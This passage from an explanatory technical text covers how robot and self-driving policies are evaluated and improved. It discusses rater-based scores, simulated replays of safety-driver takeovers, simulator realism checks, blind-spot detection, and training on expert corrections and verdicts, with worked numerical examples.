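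$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\ 0\right\}}.$$

For a rated path that starts at 11 metres per second (25 mph) or faster, the limits are 4 metres along the path and 1 metre across it at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. The limits shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 metres per second. The calculation takes the best result from the three paths at each time, averages the two results and raises any average below 4 to 4.

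For example, a plan might be 6 metres ahead of a path rated 10 at the 3-second mark and 7 metres ahead of it at 5 seconds. The other two paths are too far away to affect the score. At 3 seconds the plan is at 1.5 times the 4-metre limit, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. At 5 seconds it is within the limit and scores 10. The final score is the average of the two, 6.6.

The score has several weaknesses. A sensible plan that no rater considered scores 4, the same as one that drives into a wall. The boxes are also so long that the score can miss a serious mistake. For example, if the best path brakes from 25 mph and stops before a pedestrian crossing, a plan that ends 7 metres further on can still get full marks.

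Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that the score ignores where the car is between the two times. A policy trained to maximise it could learn to pass through both boxes while moving implausibly in between, or to match whichever highly rated path is easiest. For training, they therefore added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds and replaced the best match with a weighted combination of all the rated paths.

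Lu and colleagues also report that the recorded human driving scored 8.13. When they generated 128 plans for each situation and used the raters' scores to pick the best, the average was 9.14. A good human path gets a low score if it falls outside the boxes, so the higher average does not mean the plans were better than the human driving. A car on the road also has no raters' scores to help it choose a plan.

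Small differences between policies' scores may be due to chance. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists two published methods that scored 7.84 and 7.856 on the hidden test set. If scores on single runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, even a plain average over the set's 1,505 runs would have a standard error of about 0.05. Testing both methods on the same runs makes the comparison more precise, but chance could still easily explain a gap of 0.016.

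The test is also open-loop, meaning the policy's plan does not change what happens next. Other road users do not respond to it, and small errors cannot compound. Xu and colleagues chose this design because realistic simulation of camera images takes too many resources. They support the score by showing that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model relevant training, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. A useful measure would be expected to rise with these changes, but the increase does not show that the score predicts safety on the road.

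*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares other open-loop measures with driving quality in a simulator that responds to the car. The distance between a plan and the recorded human path had no significant correlation with driving quality. A measure that also checks for collisions and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it across eight methods. The study did not test the Rater Feedback Score.

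### Replaying a takeover in simulation

When a safety driver takes over, the recording shows only what the driver did. Engineers can replay the takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo did this.

The simulation starts Waymo's software from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and feeds it the recorded sensor data. It uses the software version that was driving that day, since a newer one may have learned from the same event. A computer then checks whether the simulated car would overlap with the recorded position of any other road user.

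An overlap in a replay does not prove that a collision would have happened. In one example, a car starts to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, so the safety driver takes over and keeps going. In the replay, the car slows and the vehicle behind drives into it, because that vehicle continues at full speed as it did in the recording. A real driver would probably have braked.

In simulations, Waymo's engineers replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people react to danger. The model has a reaction time and limits on braking and swerving. If the simulated vehicles still collide, the engineers estimate the severity from what the car hit and the speed and angle of the impact.

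Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones over about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, mostly in 2019. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. No contact was more severe than S1, but 13 of the 17 at that level were simulated, so a count of actual collisions alone would have left those 13 out.

The results depend heavily on how simulated people react. For example, if two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 15 metres per second and the front car brakes to a stop, the driver behind has 20/15, or about 1.3 seconds, to react, assuming both cars can brake equally hard. A model with a reaction time of 1 second always predicts no collision. If one real driver in five takes longer than 1.3 seconds, 100 such events would cause about 20 collisions. Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single response to each situation, and noted that modelling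 a range of responses would be possible but more complex.

The method may also miss some contacts, because it models another person's reaction only after finding an overlap. If a cyclist swerved because the safety driver sounded the horn, the recording shows the cyclist out of the way and the replay finds no overlap, even though the cyclist might have kept going straight without the takeover.

Simulated traffic can react to other vehicles and still be unrealistic. Many simulators use the intelligent driver model, a formula that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the gap ahead but never makes it swerve. *CaRL* (2025) reports that in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, human driving scored 93.5 out of 100 when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, but 80.3 when they followed the formula.

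*nuPlan-R* (2025) compares the formula with traffic that learned its behaviour from data. On a set of hard situations, the choice of traffic changed which planner came out ahead:

| Driving the car | Score with formula traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner, a learned planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human driving | 68.8 | 85.9 |

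PDM-Closed plans with the same formula, which may explain its advantage in traffic that the formula controls. The higher human score suggests that the learned traffic is more realistic, but it does not prove that this traffic would react correctly to a driverless car.

*DRARL* (2025) warns that a policy trained on replayed takeovers, in which other road users don't react to it, can adapt to their exact recorded movements and become more dangerous in other situations.

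No recording can confirm that a replay was right, because each real drive has only one outcome. In a simulator, researchers can run the same situation twice with different actions, so they know both outcomes. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) does this to test models that predict video of alternative outcomes. Its vehicles follow fixed scripts, so the test does not show whether a model can predict how other drivers would react. A replay is therefore limited evidence that a takeover prevented a crash.

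### Checking the simulator

Experts can judge whether a simulator is realistic, but if the questions are general, they may focus on how it looks. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), the largest group of comments about realism concerned objects in the scene. Of these, 32 were positive, on features such as car design, and 14 were negative. A company would learn more by asking experts about particular behaviour, such as how far a car slides on wet leaves or how small a gap drivers accept when merging.

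Researchers can also run what they call a Turing test, asking people whether a clip is real or simulated. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) showed 21 people videos of real and simulated merging. They got 119 of 213 answers right, or about 56%. Guessing alone would produce a score at least this high about 5% of the time. But the test was small, so the result is also consistent with people being right 63% of the time.

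People can score near 50% when asked which clips are real, even if they can see a difference between real and simulated ones. *A Turing Test for Crowds* (Webster and Amos, 2019) tested 384 student volunteers, who could reliably distinguish real crowds from simulated ones but were overwhelmingly unable to say which were real. Asking people to sort clips into two unlabelled groups would detect such a difference.

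The choice of raters can also affect the results. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 51 people rated 12 videos of near-collisions from three sources. The researchers excluded seven people for inattentive or biased answers. Such exclusions can be reasonable, but removing people who rated every video similarly makes differences between the sources look clearer. Researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see the ratings and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

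A simulator that looks realistic to every reviewer may still fail to predict a machine's failures. A simulated shirt can look perfect but slide too easily through the gripper, while a plain grey one with the right friction may reveal every bad grasp. Reviewers can also easily miss rare behaviour, such as a driver running a red light, even though a car's safety may depend on how it responds. If 1 in 200 real drivers does this and no simulated driver ever does, someone who watches ten clips of real drivers has only about a 5% chance of seeing the difference.

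It is therefore better to compare failures in the simulator with failures in reality. The overall rates are not enough. Suppose engineers recreate 100 real runs in a simulator and get these results:

| | Failed in simulation | Passed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in reality | 1 | 9 |
| Passed in reality | 9 | 81 |

The failure rate is 10% both in simulation and in reality, but the simulator doesn't help predict which runs will fail in reality. Only one of the 10 runs that failed in simulation also failed in reality, the same rate as for the other runs. In the robot-arm tests by Badithela and colleagues, how well simulated scores matched real ones depended on the policy and the starting positions.

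Comparing rates also takes many runs when failures are rare. With 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated runs and a 2% failure rate in each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. Engineers should check whether the simulator predicts the effect of a change, too. If new software halves the failures in simulation but not on the street, the simulator is a poor guide for choosing software, even if it was accurate for the old version.

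A simulator can still be useful for finding faults when engineers don't know whether its overall failure rate is right, because they can confirm each fault on a real robot. The doctoral thesis *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes software that recreates a recorded run in simulation and then varies it to make it harder. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, evaluated the software for six months. The tests found faults that manual testing had missed, and the company made the tests a required step before each release.

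### Finding what the simulator leaves out

A policy trained in a simulator can learn only the distinctions that the simulator contains. The blind-spot method from the earlier example of the ambulance and the white cars uses human feedback to find the missing distinctions. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) defines a blind spot as a situation, as the machine represents it, that matches at least one real situation in which the machine's action would be unacceptable.

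They tested the method on two simple games, each with a training version and a changed version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, the machine learned to move a paddle under falling fruit. The changed version added bad fruit that the machine had to avoid, but it received only the positions of the fruit and paddle, so good and bad fruit looked identical. In FlappyBird, the machine could not distinguish copper pipes from steel ones, although it had to fly lower for copper pipes.

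The simulated human expert judged actions or showed the right one in randomly chosen situations, demonstrated the whole task, or watched the machine and corrected it. A strict version accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the worst mistakes.

After the Dawid–Skene algorithm combined the conflicting labels, a classifier learned which other situations were likely to be blind spots. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the machine can sense. For example, a car with no category for ambulances could still learn to ask for help near large white vehicles.

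The table gives the results for Catcher in situations missing from the feedback. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of blind spots found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts in random situations | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Expert's actions in random situations | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 |
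| Demonstrations followed by verdicts | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Feedback on random situations gave the best results, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that people cannot realistically give feedback that way. Demonstrations did badly with a lenient expert because a good player avoids bad fruit and so never shows what to do near it. Corrections, by contrast, cover the situations the machine reaches.

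In FlappyBird with a lenient expert, a machine averaged −316 points when it never asked for help and 13 when it always asked. When it used a blind-spot model learned from corrections, it asked 14% of the time and averaged −125, which closed 58% of the gap. When it used a model learned from demonstrations followed by verdicts, it asked 5% of the time and averaged −373, worse than never asking.

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), a later version, allowed for imperfect demonstrations and imperfectly trained policies. These imperfections sometimes improved results, partly because an expert who makes mistakes shows a wider range of situations. The paper also proposed supplementing demonstrations with a few corrections.

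These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the machines received only three to five numbers about each situation, far less than a modern car receives from its cameras. But the basic problem remains. If a simulator's school buses have no stop arms, a policy cannot learn from it what an extended arm means, however long it trains. A reviewer who sees the car pass a real bus with its arm extended can tell engineers what to add to the simulator.

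### Teaching software the reviewers' standard

Simulators can produce far more runs than people can watch, so engineers need software, which testers call an oracle, to judge most of them. In *Human-In-The-Loop Oracle Learning for Simulation-Based Testing*, Chia, Kang and Timperley (2025) propose having people help an oracle learn to tell good runs from bad ones. They argue that this would take less effort than labelling every training example and be more accurate than learning without labels. They outline the idea but do not test it. Reviewers would still have to check some of the oracle's verdicts, given how often the automatic judges in *FailBench* were wrong.

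If the standard is precise enough, people can write it as formal rules instead. Sanano, An and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-SMART*, use signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about values that change over time. It includes the operators $G$ for "always", $F$ for "eventually" and $U$ for "until". A rule for school buses could be

$$G\big(\text{stopped for a bus with active signals} \rightarrow (\text{speed}=0\ \ U\ \ \text{signals off})\big).$$

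Software can check this rule on every recorded run and measure by how much the machine kept within it or broke it. For example, the score for a speed limit is the limit minus the machine's top speed during the run. A delivery robot with a limit of 2 metres per second scores 0.3 if its top speed was 1.7, and −0.3 if it was 2.3.

Sanano and colleagues tested the approach on a policy that drove in the video game *Mario Kart*. They wrote three rules and checked 100 runs against them. They then changed the policy's rewards to discourage violations, retrained it and checked 100 runs of the retrained policy.

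| Rule | Runs that complied, before and after | Worst score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stay below the speed limit | 30%, then 83% | −12, then −10 |
| Return to the track within 60 time steps | 8%, then 99% | −19, then −19 |
| Finish a lap within 1,100 time steps | 86%, then 100% | 0, then 1 |

After retraining, far more runs stayed on the track, but the worst run scored no better on this measure than the worst run before. Reviewers should check both the compliance rate and the worst individual runs.

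A formal check can only find violations of rules that someone has written, and it needs accurate information about the run. If a car's software records a school bus's signals as off when they are flashing, a check that relies on that record will pass the run. People would have to confirm the signals from the video, at least in a sample of runs.

Engineers also need to check a rule's limits when they use it somewhere new. Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator test with 220 routes, judges comfort by limits similar to those in earlier driving tests. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that researchers had not previously examined whether such checks still measure comfort in a simulator where the car's actions affect what happens next. A car that stands still for the whole route could pass a comfort rule, so the rule has to be combined with one about reaching the destination.

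## Training on experts' corrections and verdicts

If delivery robots keep driving off the same kind of kerb, engineers can retrain the policy on the experts' corrections or verdicts. A correction gives the policy an action to copy, but a verdict covers a whole run, so engineers need a way to work out which actions were good.

### Learning from the machine's own mistakes

The simplest way to train a policy is to have it copy an expert. Engineers collect pairs, each with an observation $o$ (what the machine sensed) and the expert's action $a^*$. A computer then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average difference between the policy's actions and the expert's:

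$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,a^*)\in D}\lVert \pi_\theta(o)-a^*\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs and $\pi_\theta(o)$ is the action the policy chooses.

This loss works badly when there are two good actions. If half the experts steer left of a post and half steer right, the policy learns the average, which steers into the post. Many newer policies use flow matching instead. Training mixes the expert's action $a^*$ with random noise $z$ to get $(1-\alpha)a^*+\alpha z$, and the network learns to predict the direction $z-a^*$. Once deployed, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards until it reaches an action. Depending on the starting noise, the policy may steer left or right of the post, but it seldom steers into it.

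Neither loss prevents compounding error if all the examples come from experts doing the task well. The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. Engineers train a first policy on demonstrations and let it run. An expert then gives the right action for every situation the policy reached, including those where it was already going wrong. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain on all of them and repeat the process with the new policy.

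Ross and colleagues also showed mathematically why this helps. With error rate $\varepsilon$ and run length $T$, the worst-case total error from copying demonstrations grows with $\varepsilon T^2$. For DAgger it grows with $u\varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total if the expert acts from then on. In the earlier example, with one error in 1,000 decisions and 100 decisions per run, the worst case was about 4.9 wrong decisions per run. If each mistake added at most five wrong decisions, DAgger's worst case would be 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because its error rate covers the situations the policy itself reaches, which may be harder to learn.

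Additional perfect demonstrations would provide few examples of recovering from mistakes. Suppose a shirt-folding robot grips the sleeve badly in one run out of ten, while an expert does so once in 1,000 folds. Another 1,000 expert demonstrations would contain about one bad grip to recover from, but 1,000 of the robot's own runs would contain about 100. Ross and colleagues saw the same effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, where a person demonstrated the steering. Training on more of the person's laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

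DAgger is awkward for people because they have to indicate how they would steer while their input has no effect on the machine's movement. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version that Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the expert watches, takes control when the machine gets into trouble and hands control back afterwards. Only the expert's own actions become new training examples. Most of the later methods in this section collect corrections in this way, but ARMADA uses a detector to determine when to call a person.

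### Weighting the data around a takeover

HG-DAgger does not train on what the robot did well between takeovers. Sirius, which Huihan Liu and colleagues introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), uses that data as well, but weights each type of data differently. The robot's actions just before a takeover get no weight, because they probably caused the problem. The human's actions during takeovers get half of the total weight, because they show what to do in the hardest situations. Demonstrations are weighted by their share of the dataset, and the robot's other actions get the remaining weight.

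The weight is the share that engineers want divided by the actual share. In a hypothetical dataset it could look like this:

| Part of the data | Actual share | Share in training | Weight of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot in control | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report that Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots.

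It matters how much data engineers exclude from just before a person's correction. If the person takes a second to react, a robot that acts 30 times a second will record 30 bad actions first. If engineers exclude only the last half second, the policy will learn to copy the other 15. If they exclude ten seconds, they will lose good actions as well.

Heavy weights can also make a policy too cautious. Suppose a delivery robot's cameras cannot tell a harmless shadow from a low step. In 5% of these encounters an expert took over and stopped the robot, and in the other 95% the robot rightly drove on. With the weights in the table, stopping gets 36% of the training weight for this situation. That may be worthwhile if falling down a step causes expensive damage, but it would leave many robots stopped in front of shadows.

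### What an expert's silence can show

Sirius treats the robot's unsupervised-looking actions as worth copying because the expert let them pass. *Learning from Interventions* (2020), by Jonathan Spencer and colleagues, makes this idea explicit. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that experts tolerate a machine's behaviour until it becomes bad enough. If $C(o,a)$ is the expected future cost of an action and $B$ is the expert's limit, then

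$$C(o,a)\le B\ \text{ while the expert waits},\qquad C(o,a)>B\ \text{ when the expert steps in}.$$

During the takeover, the expert's action should also have a lower cost than the alternatives. The method searches for a cost function that violates these conditions as little as possible, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. In driving tests, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, which is about a minute of driving.

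When an expert doesn't intervene, it means only that the robot's action was good enough. An expert may let a robot fold a shirt slowly and crookedly because taking over would be more trouble. Training the robot to copy those actions would preserve these flaws.

The expert also has to be watching. Suppose 2% of a robot's moments need a takeover and the expert catches 90% of them. Only about 0.2% of the moments without a takeover are then bad. But the person with ten screens in the earlier example saw only 27% of failures in time. At that rate, about 1.5% of the moments without a takeover are bad, hardly better than the 2% with nobody watching. A company that wants to train on moments without a takeover should therefore record which screen the expert was looking at, and leave the moments the expert wasn't watching unlabelled.

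### Judging each action with a value estimate

Corrections can fix large mistakes but do little to improve speed or smoothness. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence point out that a takeover disrupts the task and that even skilled operators vary in quality. Their method, RECAP, learns from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own runs, good and bad.

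People first label each run as a success or a failure. Because a failed run can still contain many good actions, the method also trains a second model, the value function, to predict from the camera images how well the rest of the run will go. A run loses 1 point at each time step and many more if it fails. The value $V$ is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, lowered further by the risk of failing.

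The next step is to calculate each action's advantage, which shows whether things went better or worse than the value function expected. Over the next $N$ steps, with $r$ as the points at each step, it is

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t).$$

For example, suppose a shirt lies flat, 90% of runs from this point succeed after 300 more steps, and a failure counts as 1,000 steps. The value is −(0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 1,000) = −370. If the robot spends 20 steps getting a good grip on a sleeve, and 95% of runs then succeed after 280 more steps, the new value is −316 and the advantage is −20 − 316 + 370 = +34. If it drops the sleeve during those 20 steps instead, and only 60% of runs then succeed after 300 more steps, the new value is −580 and the advantage is −20 − 580 + 370 = −230.

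Software labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task and "negative" otherwise. It labels all human corrections "positive", on the assumption that experts correct well. The policy then trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. During deployment, engineers always set this input to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that did better than expected.

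Suppose a robot grips a sleeve by the edge 30% of the time and by the middle 70% of the time, and that 80% of the edge grips get a positive label, against 20% of the middle grips. Positively labeled edge grips then make up 24% of all grips, and positively labeled middle grips make up 14%. A policy given the positive label will grip the edge 24/38, or 63%, of the time. The negative examples still help, because the network learns from them what shirts and grippers look like and which actions go with the negative label.

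Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. For espresso and for button-up shirts, the hardest laundry item they measured, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These sessions show that the robots can run for hours, but the success rates are better evidence of reliability.

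The method combines the corrections with the robots' own runs, so the gains do not show how much the corrections contributed. The value function also depends on the original verdicts. If reviewers mark deliveries to the wrong door as successful, the value function will learn that approaching the wrong door predicts success, and thousands of actions will get the wrong label.

### Two operators and twelve robots

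Collecting corrections takes a lot of expert time if each robot needs its own expert to watch it, drive it and tidy up after it. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people with different jobs look after twelve robots.

The floor operator walks among the robots, watches them and puts objects back after each run. They carry a small Bluetooth keyboard and can stop any robot that looks likely to fail. The teleoperator sits elsewhere with a virtual-reality headset and takes control of the stopped robot. Training a good teleoperator can take weeks or months. To insert test tubes, for example, a teleoperator has to learn to slow down near the hole and lift the tube high enough to clear it.

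The floor operator sees so many runs that recurring weaknesses become obvious, and can then set up the scene to reproduce them. Each stop also provides training data for a model that predicts when a robot needs help. The camera image at the moment of the stop is a positive example, and images from ordinary operation are negative examples.

Training robots on their own successful runs can also teach them the mistakes in those runs. For example, a policy that has learned to recover may drop a test tube, pick it up, drop it again and finally succeed. Copying the whole run would teach it to drop tubes. Software called VLAC-CUT therefore estimates how close the robot is to finishing at each point and cuts the run into segments. It keeps those that make progress or recover from an error, and removes those that are idle or lead to failure. RECAP would keep the bad segments with a negative label,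 but Zhai and colleagues did not find a reliable way to learn from bad segments.

Zhai and colleagues tested the value of the cut runs by training two policies from the same starting point in each round. Both received the same number of corrections, but only one also received the cut runs. The tasks took place at a laboratory bench.

| Task and round | Corrections | Success before | Corrections only | Corrections and cut runs |
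|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker into refrigerator, first | 201 | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Beaker into refrigerator, second | 242 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Plate into reader, first | 168 | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Plate into reader, second | 134 | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Four test tubes to another rack, first | 352 | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Four test tubes to another rack, second | 300 | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| Beaker onto stirrer, first | 230 | 55% | 70% | 90% |

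The average gain was about 14 percentage points with corrections alone and 31 with the cut runs added. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials per policy. If so, a difference such as 45% against 55% could easily be chance. But all seven comparisons favour the cut runs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

The policies with cut runs had between 100 and 334 extra segments to learn from, while the others had none of the robots' own runs, so the gain reflects both the extra data and the cutting. The cutting is also imperfect. On 3,515 held-out recordings, VLAC-CUT correctly judged whether the task was complete at the end in 84% of cases. It was much less reliable at picking out setbacks, with an average precision of 39% (100% would mean that it ranked every real setback above every other moment). The best other method reached 22%.

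Training on corrections made the robots slower at first. Moving the test tubes took 93 seconds with the original policy and 105 after the first round, because the robot still made mistakes but now spent time recovering from them. After the second round, the task took 93 seconds again and the robot succeeded far more often. A company that judged the first round by speed alone might have stopped too early, because successes per hour rose from 14 to 20 after that round and to 37 after the second.

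Both policies in each comparison came from the same arrangement of two people and twelve robots. The results therefore do not show whether giving the two people separate jobs works better than having each of them do everything.

### Learning from pass or fail on 96 robots

Some robots can improve further without new expert actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes three stages of training on five table-top tasks. The robots first copied human demonstrations, then learned from corrections collected with HG-DAgger, and finally from their own successful runs. In the last stage, people gave verdicts but no corrections.

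The researchers tested each policy 120 times, 60 times on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. Using different robots matters because even robots of the same model differ slightly in calibration and wear. Six human teleoperators also did each task 20 times.

| Task | Robots in last stage | After demonstrations | After corrections | After own successes | Human teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
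| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screwing together a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

After training on corrections, the policies did about as well as the people who controlled the robots by hand, so copying people more closely might not have raised success much further. The last stage of training could raise it further because the policies copied only runs that had worked.

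A policy can improve by copying its own successful runs. Suppose it uses two grips equally often, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 60%. It succeeds in 75% of runs, and the better grip accounts for 60% of those successes. If it copies its successes, it will use the better grip 60% of the time and succeed in 78% of runs. A second round raises its success rate to about 81%.

Training a policy to copy its own successes cannot teach it an action it never tries. After training on demonstrations alone, the phone-packing policy succeeded in only 2 of 120 trials, so it had hardly any successes to copy. It first needed training on corrections until it often succeeded.

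Copying all successes equally was not enough either, so the researchers used failures to choose which parts of the successes to practise more. When a run fails, software takes about three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end. It searches the successful runs for the ten most similar sequences, allowing for differences in speed. It then extends each match by a second on either side and trains the policy on those actions more often.

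If $w$ is an action sequence's priority, each failure changes it to

$$w_{\text{new}}=0.88\,w_{\text{old}}+(\text{share of the sequence inside a match}).$$

If several matches overlap a sequence, their shares add up. A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if the sequence lies wholly inside one match and falls to 0.44 if it lies outside them all. The policy is therefore more than three times as likely to train on a fully matched sequence as on an unmatched one. It never copies the failed actions.

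With 16 robots packing phones, this method raised the policy from 79.2% to 86.7%. Without the matching, the policy fell to 64.2%. Leaving out the extra second on either side lowered it to 57.5%, and sending new versions to the robots too often lowered it to 75.0%. Of the six altered versions the researchers tried, four ended up worse than the starting policy, so a company that adopts the method cannot assume that its first choice of settings will help.

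Three seconds may also be too short for some tasks. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn can leave the parcel at the wrong door ten minutes later. The last three seconds of that run would show an ordinary drop-off, so the software would give the policy more practice at putting parcels down rather than on the turn it got wrong.

#### Small fleets could make the policy worse

When two of the policies learned from corrections on a single robot, their success rates fell almost to zero, from 15.8% to 0.8% at the charger task and from 63.3% to 1.7% at stool assembly. The researchers suggest that the policies overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's behaviour. Adding robots helped up to a point, but success at stool assembly fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16, possibly because the operators could not keep up.

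The last stage had the same weakness. With two robots, the charger task dropped from 60.0% to 40.0%. Phone packing improved steadily with the size of the fleet, but only fleets of 16 or more beat the starting policy:

| Robots packing phones | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after training on own successes | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet supplied more runs and more varied ones. The results do not show whether a small fleet could do as well by collecting data for longer.

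#### How far the results reach

The last stage started with a policy that corrections had already improved and added many more runs, so the rise from 81.0% to 97.3% does not show that training on verdicts improves a policy more than training on corrections. A fair comparison would train one copy of a policy on verdicts and another on corrections, with the same robot time and hours of human work for each.

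The researchers also built their own versions of the competing methods. Their version of RECAP, trained for one round, averaged 11.5 points lower than their own method, but it had only 458 new runs of phone packing, compared with 9,834 from the 96-robot session. Their version of RLT, a reinforcement-learning method, averaged 12.3 points lower after training on a single robot with about 40 runs of phone packing. Both differences reflect the amount of data as well as the quality of the method.

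The human mean of 80.7% also depends on the particular people and equipment tested. The six teleoperators worked through a remote-control system, under strict rules that could fail a run for a single missed grasp. One of them packed the phone correctly 5 times out of 20, while two others each did so 19 times. People using their own hands would probably do much better.

Even 120 trials leave considerable uncertainty at high success rates. For phone packing, 118 successes in 120 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 94.1% to 99.5%. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a week could therefore have about 50 failures a week or nearly 600. The flower-arranging policy gained only one success in 120 trials, which is no evidence of improvement.

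Collecting verdicts also takes work. One session had 9,834 runs, about as many as the delivery company's experts could review in 25 weeks, and someone had to reset the table after each run. AgiBot, which makes the robots, took part in the study. In all the tasks, a failed attempt could end harmlessly, but a self-driving car cannot safely learn to merge on a public road by failing a fifth of its attempts.

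When experts wrongly pass a failed run, the policy is trained to copy it. If 79.2% of runs succeed, and experts catch 90% of failures and pass 95% of successes (the sensitivity and specificity used earlier), about 2.7% of the runs they pass are failures. These errors may do little harm if they are scattered. But if the experts always miss the same fault, such as a cable in the wrong compartment, the policy will learn to repeat it.

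### When corrections do harm

The first moments of a takeover are often clumsy because the operator has to find the right position and may hesitate or jerk the arm. In its correction stage, *Learning from Fleet Experience* left out examples from the start of each takeover. It also used an action sequence, usually one second of movement, only if a person had supplied all of it.

The researchers also ignored the examples in each training batch that the policy predicted worst, typically 5 to 10% of them. This removes some clumsy actions but can also remove good ones because, as the researchers acknowledge, a poor prediction does not prove the human action was wrong. The operator may have done something right that the policy has not learned yet.

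RECAP has the opposite risk because it labels every correction "positive", whether good or bad. ROVE, a 2026 method for humanoid robots, is based on the assumption that human interventions are imperfect. Zhai and colleagues describe it as giving priority to the most valuable behaviour within runs of mixed quality. A box-packing robot, for example, might learn from the moment when the operator freed a stuck lid but give less weight to the two failed pushes before it. The approach depends on the software distinguishing valuable actions from poor ones. If it gives a low score to an unfamiliar but correct rescue, the policy will not learn what the expert stepped in to teach.

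Operators can also teach a policy their habits. One may lift a cup by the handle and another by the rim, and a policy that learns from both may hesitate between them. Using a single operator avoids this conflict, but that person's bad habits can spread to the whole fleet. A company can choose one way to do each difficult step, have several trained people supply corrections for it, and record who supplied each one. If the success rate falls after retraining, engineers can retrain without each operator's corrections in turn to see whether it recovers.

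A policy can lose old skills while it learns new ones. Retraining the delivery robots only on this month's kerb corrections may also change the parameters that made them good at opening gates. To counter this, engineers usually keep old data in the training set. Zhai and colleagues combined original demonstrations, corrections and cut runs in roughly equal parts. Amin and colleagues started each round of RECAP from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, so that unwanted changes would not build up.

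Another remedy is to limit how much any surprising example can change the policy. The HELP system can multiply each example's loss $L$ by

$$e^{-L/\tau},$$

where engineers choose $\tau$. With $\tau=1$, an example with a loss of 0.1 keeps 90% of its influence, while one with a loss of 3 keeps 5%. As the policy comes to predict an action better, its influence grows. This protects old skills, but it also slows down learning from the unfamiliar recoveries that made the corrections worth collecting.

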